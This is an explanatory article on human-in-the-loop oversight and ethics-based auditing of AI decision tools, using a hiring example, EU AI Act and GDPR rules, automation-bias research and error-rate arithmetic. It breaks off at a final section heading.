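# Human-in-the-loop oversight and ethics-based auditing of AI systems

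## From ethical principles to working checks

Human-in-the-loop oversight and ethics-based auditing are two ways of checking that an AI system treats people acceptably. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. In an ethics-based audit, an auditor collects evidence about a system, or the organisation behind it, and compares it with stated ethical principles. Employers, lenders and hospitals now use software to help choose whom to interview, decide who gets a loan and diagnose patients. Both checks are meant to ensure that principles such as fairness and accountability apply to those decisions.

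### The gap between principles and practice

Ethical principles for AI came before practical ways to check systems against them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents setting out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency featured in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. A shorter list from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls is now a common summary: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, write that the published guidelines broadly converge on these five, although Jobin and colleagues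 found beneficence in only 41 of their 84 documents, autonomy in 34, and no principle in all of them.

Even where organisations chose the same word, they often meant different things by it. Some of the documents ask developers to disclose source code in the name of transparency. Others ask them to disclose how a system uses data, its limitations, or who is responsible for it. A developer could therefore satisfy one document but not another. Fairness raises a further problem because some of its definitions are incompatible. An employer can put forward the same share of male and female applicants, or it can require the same minimum score from every applicant. If men's and women's scores differ on average, it usually cannot do both, and a policy document's use of the word "justice" does not determine which it should choose.

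Mökander and colleagues describe two ways that applying ethical principles can go wrong. People can read a principle so strictly that the resulting system becomes mechanical, or so loosely that the principle gives no guidance. Loose readings also permit "ethics shopping", where an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", where it makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports a related warning from several scholars that a company may publish an ethics statement in place of real accountability.

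Somebody therefore has to turn each principle into something a developer can build or an official can check. *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research*, a review of 425 sources on how to develop an ethical system, had to do this before it could sort the available tools. It translated the five principles into concrete system requirements, removing some of the vagueness at each step.

Industry has since narrowed this gap, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Before about 2022, developers who tested for unfairness mostly improvised, often after a public embarrassment, whereas many in the later studies had established procedures and dedicated staff. Yet more than 100 of the papers still describe guidelines and tools as too abstract for the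 daily work of building a system, and more than 120 report that companies put other AI work first. Some practitioners feared that their own processes were turning into box-ticking. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how anyone designs AI systems, but it bases this on a 2019 paper, which predates most of the changes that Deng and colleagues document. Companies now appear to do much more about ethics than they did, but nobody can yet say how much good it does.

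### One hiring tool, two kinds of check

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to recommend either an interview or a rejection for each of 1,000 applicants. This is a fairly ordinary situation. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a recommender system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and look at about 106 for a typical job.

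With a human in the loop, a reviewer checks each of the tool's recommendations and must approve every rejection before it goes out. An employer could also let the tool send rejections by itself while someone watches and steps in when needed, which is called having a human on the loop. Human oversight is the general term for both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, people monitor the system and intervene when monitoring reveals a problem. To intervene, a person must be able to recognize that action is needed and have the power to act.

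Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a piece of software. For the hiring tool, an auditor would gather the recommendations on the same 1,000 applications, the records of how the provider built and tested the tool, and the employer's account of how its staff use it. The auditor would then judge this material against a baseline, such as a promise not to disadvantage women, and report the findings. The auditor would not interview or reject any applicants. Mökander and colleagues state that an audit provides information and that the organisation's own managers decide what to do with it.

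Oversight and auditing overlap more in practice than in this example, because Gaube and colleagues also count it as oversight when developers monitor a system's results in bulk over days or weeks and then retrain it. But checking one recommendation can catch different problems from examining the whole system.

Hiring software might misread the layout of a CV, count one year of experience instead of ten, and wrongly recommend rejection. A reviewer who opens the file can see the mistake and override the recommendation before the applicant hears anything. An auditor who compares rejection rates will almost certainly miss it, because one error among 1,000 applications barely changes a rate. Even an auditor who does find it may find it after the employer has filled the post. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about aggregate review in general, which it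 says copes with large numbers but "sees individual harm late". However, the reviewer can't catch wrong rejections if the employer asks for a check only of the applicants the tool recommends for interview.

A reviewer who checks applications one at a time can miss a pattern against one group. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, that the two groups are equally qualified, and that the tool recommends interviews for 120 of the men (20%) and 48 of the women (12%). At the men's rate, it would have recommended 80 women, 32 more than it did. A reviewer who opens the file of one of the 352 rejected women therefore has a one in eleven chance of finding someone who would have been recommended at the men's rate. Even then, the file may look normal, since a borderline candidate can reasonably go either way. The reviewer could approve every rejection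 without noticing the pattern. An auditor can see from the two percentages that the difference needs explaining, but only if the auditor knows which applicants are men and which are women, and thinks to compare them. If the tool disadvantages older women in particular, comparing all women with all men may not reveal it.

Some AI tools should not be used at all. Amazon abandoned a hiring model that, according to *Invisible Filters* (2025), marked down CVs containing terms like "women's chess club" because it had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. A reviewer can overturn such a model's recommendations one at a time, and may grow suspicious after overturning many, but someone else usually decides whether to withdraw the model. An auditor can ask whether the tool works, what it learned from and whether the employer should have bought it. *Invisible Filters* cites a 2020 review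 of commercial hiring algorithms in which vendors frequently offered no evidence for their claims to have reduced bias.

An auditor can also miss this failure if the baseline is too narrow. For example, a tool that picked applicants by lottery would select men and women at nearly the same rate in a large enough pool. An auditor who compared only those rates would pass the tool, even though it rejected good candidates for no reason.

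A tool can test well for reasons that no one reading single CVs would notice. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited their own CV sorter, which a Dutch platform for academic vacancies uses to suggest the order in which a hiring committee reads applications. The committee still makes every decision. The team tested the sorter on 300 artificial CVs, which a language model had written to represent four levels of suitability, and it ranked them almost perfectly. They then sorted the same CVs by length alone. The 75 strongest candidates filled the top 75 places, because the shortest of their CVs ran to 5,263 characters and the longest of all the others to 5,243. On this test set, the usual measures of ranking quality therefore could not show whether a sorter was judging academic merit or only length.

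The team generated a new set of CVs of similar length and found that the sorter kept its main benefit. A committee following its order would reach 95% of the suitable candidates after reading about 48% of the pile. The team also found that the first version of their button for suggesting which CV to label next increased the amount of reading. With 120 CVs labelled, a committee would have had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the suitable candidates, against 65% with no labelling. Each suggestion looked sensible by itself, and the problem showed only in the total. The developers ran this audit themselves, on artificial CVs and without human readers. It is good evidence that examining a whole system reveals faults that a case-by-case check would miss, but it does not show whether any applicant was better off.

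### Where the two tools came from

Oversight of AI grew out of the supervision of automated machinery. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when it fails. A plant operator generally knows what counts as a failure, such as a temperature above its limit, but a reviewer of job applications has no comparable measurement and must judge whether a rejection is fair. This is why Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice among an overseer's tasks. Some laws now require human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires it for high-risk systems.

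Auditing has separate origins in the study of discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers fictitious applications that were equivalent except for the applicant's name, which let them detect disparities that no single unanswered application could establish. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that in the best-known of these experiments, from 2004, applications under White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones under African American names.

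In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the audit method to internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which placed the airline's own flights above cheaper and faster ones until regulators intervened in 1984. They argued that researchers need many search results to establish a pattern, because a single suspicious result could have many causes. They set out five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting people to act as testers. They preferred the last. They thought reading the code was unpromising even if a company allowed it, because discrimination may appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data.

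Sandvig and colleagues had outside auditors in mind and expected companies to fight them. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues described a more cooperative, voluntary process that goes beyond legal compliance. The auditor is independent of the organisation's management but works with the people who run the system. This should make records easier to obtain, and it gives the auditee more influence over what the auditor examines.

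Mökander and colleagues list auditing alongside other governance mechanisms, including ethics training for developers, screening of input data, impact assessments and human-in-the-loop protocols, and they intend it to complement human oversight. Their description of human-in-the-loop protocols is ambiguous, because operators can either intervene to prevent a harmful output or be held responsible for it, and only intervention would help the applicant with the misread CV.

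### What would count as prevention

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The same standard suits audits. A check has prevented ethical failures if people suffer fewer or less severe harms in real use than they would have without it.

For the hiring tool, this means comparing what happens to applicants when a reviewer checks the recommendations with what happens when the tool runs alone. A log of 1,000 approvals can't replace this comparison, because a reviewer who approved every recommendation without opening a file would produce the same log. Overrides are better evidence, but they need checking too. If the reviewer changes 30 recommendations, correcting 18 errors and introducing 12, the employer ends up with only six fewer errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can add their own mistakes and biases,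 and that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of control, in which people are held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

An audit prevents harm only indirectly, so more has to go right. The auditor must find the fault, the employer or the provider must change something, and the change must leave applicants better off. A published report is evidence only of the auditor's work. If the employer in the example learns about the 12% and 20% figures but changes nothing, the audit hasn't prevented any harm, even though it was accurate.

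Good evidence of this kind is hard to get. Employers rarely learn how the people they turned away would have performed, and Jobindex does not even know which of the candidates its recruiters contact are hired. When researchers can compare decisions made with and without a tool, the groups may differ for other reasons. Kaya and Bogers studied tens of thousands of jobs, but recruiters chose when to consult the recommendations, partly based on how hard the job seemed to fill. Experiments that randomly assign the check would address this problem, but they are scarce. Of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two were controlled experiments.

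## Where the reviewer stands and what the law requires

An employer that wants human oversight of its hiring tool has to decide where to put the reviewer. The reviewer can approve each decision, watch the tool and interrupt it, hear appeals from rejected applicants, or study the results in bulk. These positions differ in the information, powers and time the reviewer has.

### Four positions for a reviewer

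The hiring tool in the earlier example recommended interviews for 168 of 1,000 applicants and rejected the other 832. A reviewer who must approve each rejection sees one CV, one recommendation and perhaps a score. They can change the outcome for that applicant, but not how the tool treats the next one. The employer decides how long each review can take, and one who bought the tool to save time will probably keep reviews short. Reviewing all 832 rejections takes almost 42 hours at three minutes each, or about seven hours at 30 seconds each.

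A reviewer who watches the tool sees a stream of outputs, or a dashboard with warnings, and can pull out a case or pause the whole process. They have only the time between an output and its effect to intervene. An employer can extend that time by holding each rejection for two days before sending it, but the maker of a self-driving car can't. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators blamed her distraction, and also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

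Someone who hears appeals has days or weeks, far fewer cases, and the applicant's own account, which the other reviewers lack. An applicant whose CV the tool misread can point out the error, and the reviewer can reverse the rejection if the post is still open. But the reviewer sees only the people who complain, and the Supervisor points out that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them. If ten of the 832 appeal and five succeed, reviewers learn little about the other 822.

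The reviewer of aggregate results sees selection and error rates over weeks or months. They can have the tool retrained or withdrawn, which the other reviewers usually can't, but by then the employer has already turned people away.

### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out how such positions fit together. The framework that Gaube and colleagues drew from the meeting has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who oversee the task layer, with their own goals, tools and rules. One person can belong to both, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also reports its errors. The distinction is still useful because the layers serve different purposes. In hiring, for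 example, the task layer is meant to fill the post, while the oversight layer is meant to prevent wrongful rejections.

The framework further divides the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In real-time oversight, someone stops or changes a single output before it does harm, which covers both approving each decision and watching the tool. In systemic oversight, someone reviews many cases and then changes the system, the task or the organisation. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Appeals have no separate layer, although a complaint might reach a compliance officer.

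All these overseers follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and it can fail at several points. To catch the misread CV, the reviewer must have access to the original file, notice the discrepancy and understand that it matters. They must then have the authority to override the tool and still be able to do so without unacceptable consequences. If the screen shows only a score, even a conscientious reviewer will fail at the first step.

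A hiring example illustrates the framework. An AI system trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees the system in real time. They receive warnings about bad audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and judge the interview themselves. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the scoring.

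This is a sensible division of labour, but it has weaknesses. The hiring manager is also responsible for finishing the task quickly, so the person who should slow down for a bad transcript has a reason not to. The case sets no error rate at which anyone must act and leaves this to each overseer's training and discretion. Gaube and colleagues say that writing the roles down revealed a risk that two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. They filled in similar templates for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the framework helps people find gaps on paper, but nobody measured whether it reduced harm.

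Gaube and colleagues also set out three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness. The lowest, handover, requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The hiring tool would meet this standard by passing a CV it could not read to a reviewer who was ready to deal with it. Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to find the wrong recommendations among the right ones without any warning from the tool.

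The highest standard is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Suppose the tool alone makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and the reviewer alone would make 80. If together they make 90, the reviewer has improved on the tool, but the employer would have made fewer mistakes without the tool. Only a joint total below 80 counts as synergy. An employer can't tell whether it has reached this standard unless it knows how well its reviewers would do alone, and few employers are likely to have checked.

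Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which several AI agents interact. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that developers put in place before deployment.

### What the AI Act asks of the provider

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online in its amended form, sets out the provider's duties. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must suit the system's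 risks, its autonomy and the setting, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision.

The provider must enable the deployer's reviewers to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and surprises. A reviewer of the hiring tool might need to know that it misreads CVs with two columns.
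2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article stresses this for systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker, as the hiring tool does.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that an applicant meets 70% of the requirements or that they outrank 70% of the other applicants, and those are very different things.
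4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. For the hiring tool, this presumably means that unsent rejections stay unsent.

A reviewer could have all five abilities and still approve everything. Article 14 also doesn't mention the reviewer's time, and the abilities are of little use without it.

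The second ability has attracted the most legal attention. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the provision on it is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will do much in its present form. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness and the social environment at work, most of which the deployer controls. A provider might also treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty, which they argue would fall short because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could encourage reviewers to reject good recommendations too often.

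The duty would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions. Several hundred approvals made four seconds apart would be fairly strong evidence of automation bias.

Often there is also no agreed right answer to judge the reviewer by. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's, but the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context, so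 the provider's threshold would not settle the question. Nobody can show that automation bias led the reviewer to approve the result wrongly if the right decision is unclear.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. Two people who look at the same blurred image can make the same mistake, so the second check adds less protection than it may seem. EU or national law can also lift the requirement, on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to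 someone's arrest or deportation.

### What the deployer must do, and from when

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For the hiring tool, competence would mean being able to judge an application without the tool's help, and authority would mean being able to override the tool without asking permission. Support could reasonably include enough time, though the provision does not say so. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes, but this is their interpretation and the text does not mention it.

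*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who holds the job, but not whether that person understands the tool or has ever overridden it.

None of these duties applies yet. They would have covered hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, led to a postponement. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

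The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. If an employer starts using a hiring tool in November 2027, the duties will apply to that tool only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have to bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. The same law also softened a general duty on staff training, so providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but they must take measures to support its development.

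One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which are meant to tell providers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. This matters particularly for automation bias, because Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped that the standards would refer to current research on it and so make the vague duty more specific.

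### When a human decision still counts as automated

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22, as adopted in 2016). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

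The word "solely" makes Article 22 difficult to apply. If a click on "approve" were enough to make a decision human, an employer could avoid the article by paying someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which maintained that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do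 so under the rules on automated decisions.

The same reasoning probably extends to hiring. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who gets a low score from a provider's tool, the scoring may count as the decision, even if a reviewer confirms each rejection. But the court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A reviewer who agrees with the tool 95% of the time may be approving its results without looking, or may be checking every file and finding that the tool is usually right.

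The same ambiguity appears in the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch. It uses the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The Supervisor calls this a classic case of automation bias, although frequent agreement alone does not establish bias. Its practical advice is easier to accept. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were acting alone and design the oversight accordingly. The Supervisor offers this as practical guidance, not as a legal interpretation.

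California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy regulator adopted in 2025, define human involvement more concretely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is missing, the business is using the technology without human involvement, and the rules can apply.

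A careful reviewer who almost always agrees with the tool passes California's test but might fail the SCHUFA test. California's test concerns what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, while the SCHUFA test concerns how much the score determines the outcome. California's test seems fairer to good reviewers, but it is harder to check from outside, because a regulator can count how often a reviewer agrees with the tool much more easily than it can establish whether the reviewer analysed a file.

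### Twelve assumptions about oversight

All these rules depend on a person who can recognise a problem and act on it. In its TechDispatch, the European Data Protection Supervisor rejected twelve common assumptions about such people and the systems they oversee. The Uber crash illustrates the problem with one of them, that operators are able to do the task, and HART the problem with another, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it.

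Deployers also make two assumptions about the technology, that it will run only in the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the car's driver died. The system did not detect that it had met a situation it could not handle, so it did not hand control back to the driver. A hiring tool has the same defect if it misreads a CV with complete confidence and so does not refer it to a person.

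Human oversight also assumes that reviewers within an organisation know what to do, have the authority to decide and have a workable way to override the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence between partners. The Supervisor's example of missing authority is the algorithm that standardised exam grades in England in 2020, where an advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. This example is less apt because it shows a failure to listen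 to experts about a whole system, which tells us little about reviewers of single decisions.

The Supervisor also denies that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that explanations of a system's output reliably improve oversight, and that people and machines necessarily work better together. Experiments have tested the first two claims directly, but for the third the Supervisor relies on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser control contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The account is muddled because it describes pilots who distrusted the system and struggled to override it, and then blames overreliance on automation. The crashes do show that dividing work between people and machines can fail badly when the people lack training and information.

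It is also a mistake to assume that oversight can make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its makers expected doctors to catch the errors. The Supervisor writes that many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it and that some patients received potentially harmful treatment, but the only source it gives is a blog post. Whether or not this account is accurate, an employer that expects its reviewers to catch everything has less reason to test the tool before buying it.

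The last assumption is that reviewers will want to protect the people affected. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without checking them properly because managers had set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The Supervisor believes that these employees understood enough to override the system and, in theory, had the power to do so. If so, the abilities listed in Article 14 would not have been enough to protect the people who received the notices.

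## Whether reviewers notice errors

Even a reviewer with the time, authority and will to correct a system can make its results worse, because overrides can add errors as well as remove them. Most of the outputs are right, and the reviewer has to identify the ones that are wrong.

### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In a yes-or-no task, such as choosing between an interview and a rejection, overturning a wrong output always makes it right and overturning a right one always makes it wrong. The error rate after review is therefore

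e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − h) counts the errors that the reviewer missed and (1 − e)f those that the reviewer introduced.

Suppose that 50 of the hiring tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer fixes 60% of them, which leaves 20, but also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 38. The employer ends up with 58 errors, eight more than without a reviewer. Yet the reviewer looks quite good, because they caught most of the tool's mistakes and left 96% of its correct recommendations alone.

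Review reduces the number of errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f, or, rearranged, if

h/f > (1 − e)/e

When the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19. The reviewer's ratio is only 15 (60% divided by 4%), so the check fails. The same reviewer would have very different effects on tools of different quality:

| Tool's error rate | h/f needed | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
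|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 112 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 76 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 58 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 44 |

This reviewer helps only while the tool gets more than 6.25% of cases wrong. As the tool improves, there are fewer wrong outputs to fix and more correct ones the reviewer might wrongly change, so the reviewer has to become more accurate to avoid introducing more errors than they fix.

Some errors do more harm than others, however. If the 50 wrong recommendations are all rejections of suitable applicants, and the 38 new errors are all interviews with unsuitable ones, the reviewer has prevented 30 wrongful rejections but caused 38 wasted interviews. Most people would call that an improvement, even though the number of errors rose. Multiplying (1 − e)/e by the harm of a spoiled output divided by the harm of a missed error accounts for this difference. If a wasted interview is half as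 bad as a wrongful rejection, the reviewer needs a ratio of only 9.5 and easily passes.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they act). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. If overriding a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a checker should override an output only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a right one, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong.

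The reviewer in the example could therefore do better without becoming more perceptive. Under the theory's usual assumptions (normally distributed evidence with equal spread for right and wrong outputs), a reviewer using the best criterion would fix about 16 errors and introduce about six, leaving about 40 errors instead of 50. But they would knowingly let through two-thirds of the tool's mistakes.

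*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study human oversight of unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfairness, h and f have values only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

*EduPanel* (2026) gives a rough idea of h and f in practice. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. The formula applies only roughly here because the ratings were on a scale. In a yes-or-no task, reviewers with the same ratio of 4.4 would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

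### Why reviewers miss errors

Much of the explanation predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to operators of industrial plants once a computer does most of the work. It cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Requiring reviewers of a hiring tool to type a reason for each approval may well have the same weakness.

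Automation bias can also affect an attentive reviewer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recommendation can replace the search for information or steer it. For example, a reviewer might accept a recommendation to reject an applicant without reading the CV, or might read the whole CV looking for reasons to reject. Both are more tempting when the tool has a good track record. The habit is hard to break because accepting the output of a tool that is right 99% of the time is usually the correct decision.

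Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked at images of white blood cells and decided which were cancerous. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. People become more willing to answer "no" when "yes" is rarely correct. The students were not checking an AI system's work, but a reviewer looking for a few wrong outputs among many right ones faces much the same task.

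Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the miss rate in this condition went up. A vote improves accuracy only if each voter is right more often than not, and here the typical student missed more than half of the cancerous cells. An employer that has three people check every rejection could have the same problem, because all three are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

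Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort when the system is accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. If a careful reviewer catches 60% of errors and a lazy one catches none, care raises accuracy by three percentage points when the tool is wrong 5% of the time, but by only 0.3 points when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The bonus for each point would then have to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, which the evidence suggests is too optimistic.

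Bainbridge identified a more basic problem, which is that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is not obvious why it should be good enough to correct it. A reviewer can still catch a plain mistake such as a misread CV, but will find it much harder to tell whether the tool has misjudged which of two similar candidates would do better in the post.

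Skill can also decline. Bainbridge worried that operators who had once run a plant by hand would lose that skill, and that their successors would never acquire it. The evidence on AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of AI in medical diagnosis, including one of doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed.

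A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before the period with AI and 30.0% after it. A general six-point drop therefore looks unlikely, although the unadjusted results are consistent with a loss of up to about four points. Most of the doctors had performed only around 100 examinations with the AI, and years of use might have a different effect.

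Reviewers can also trust a system too little (under-reliance). In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI had correctly given every one of those cases a high probability, but seeing its output lowered the cardiologists' error rate only slightly. Most of the mistakes involved patients with a low pressure difference across the valve, which makes the condition look milder, and the doctors evidently trusted this measurement over the AI's output.

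Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because a doctor who disagrees with a machine looks conscientious. It becomes harmful when the machine is good. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% alone on written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those without it.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

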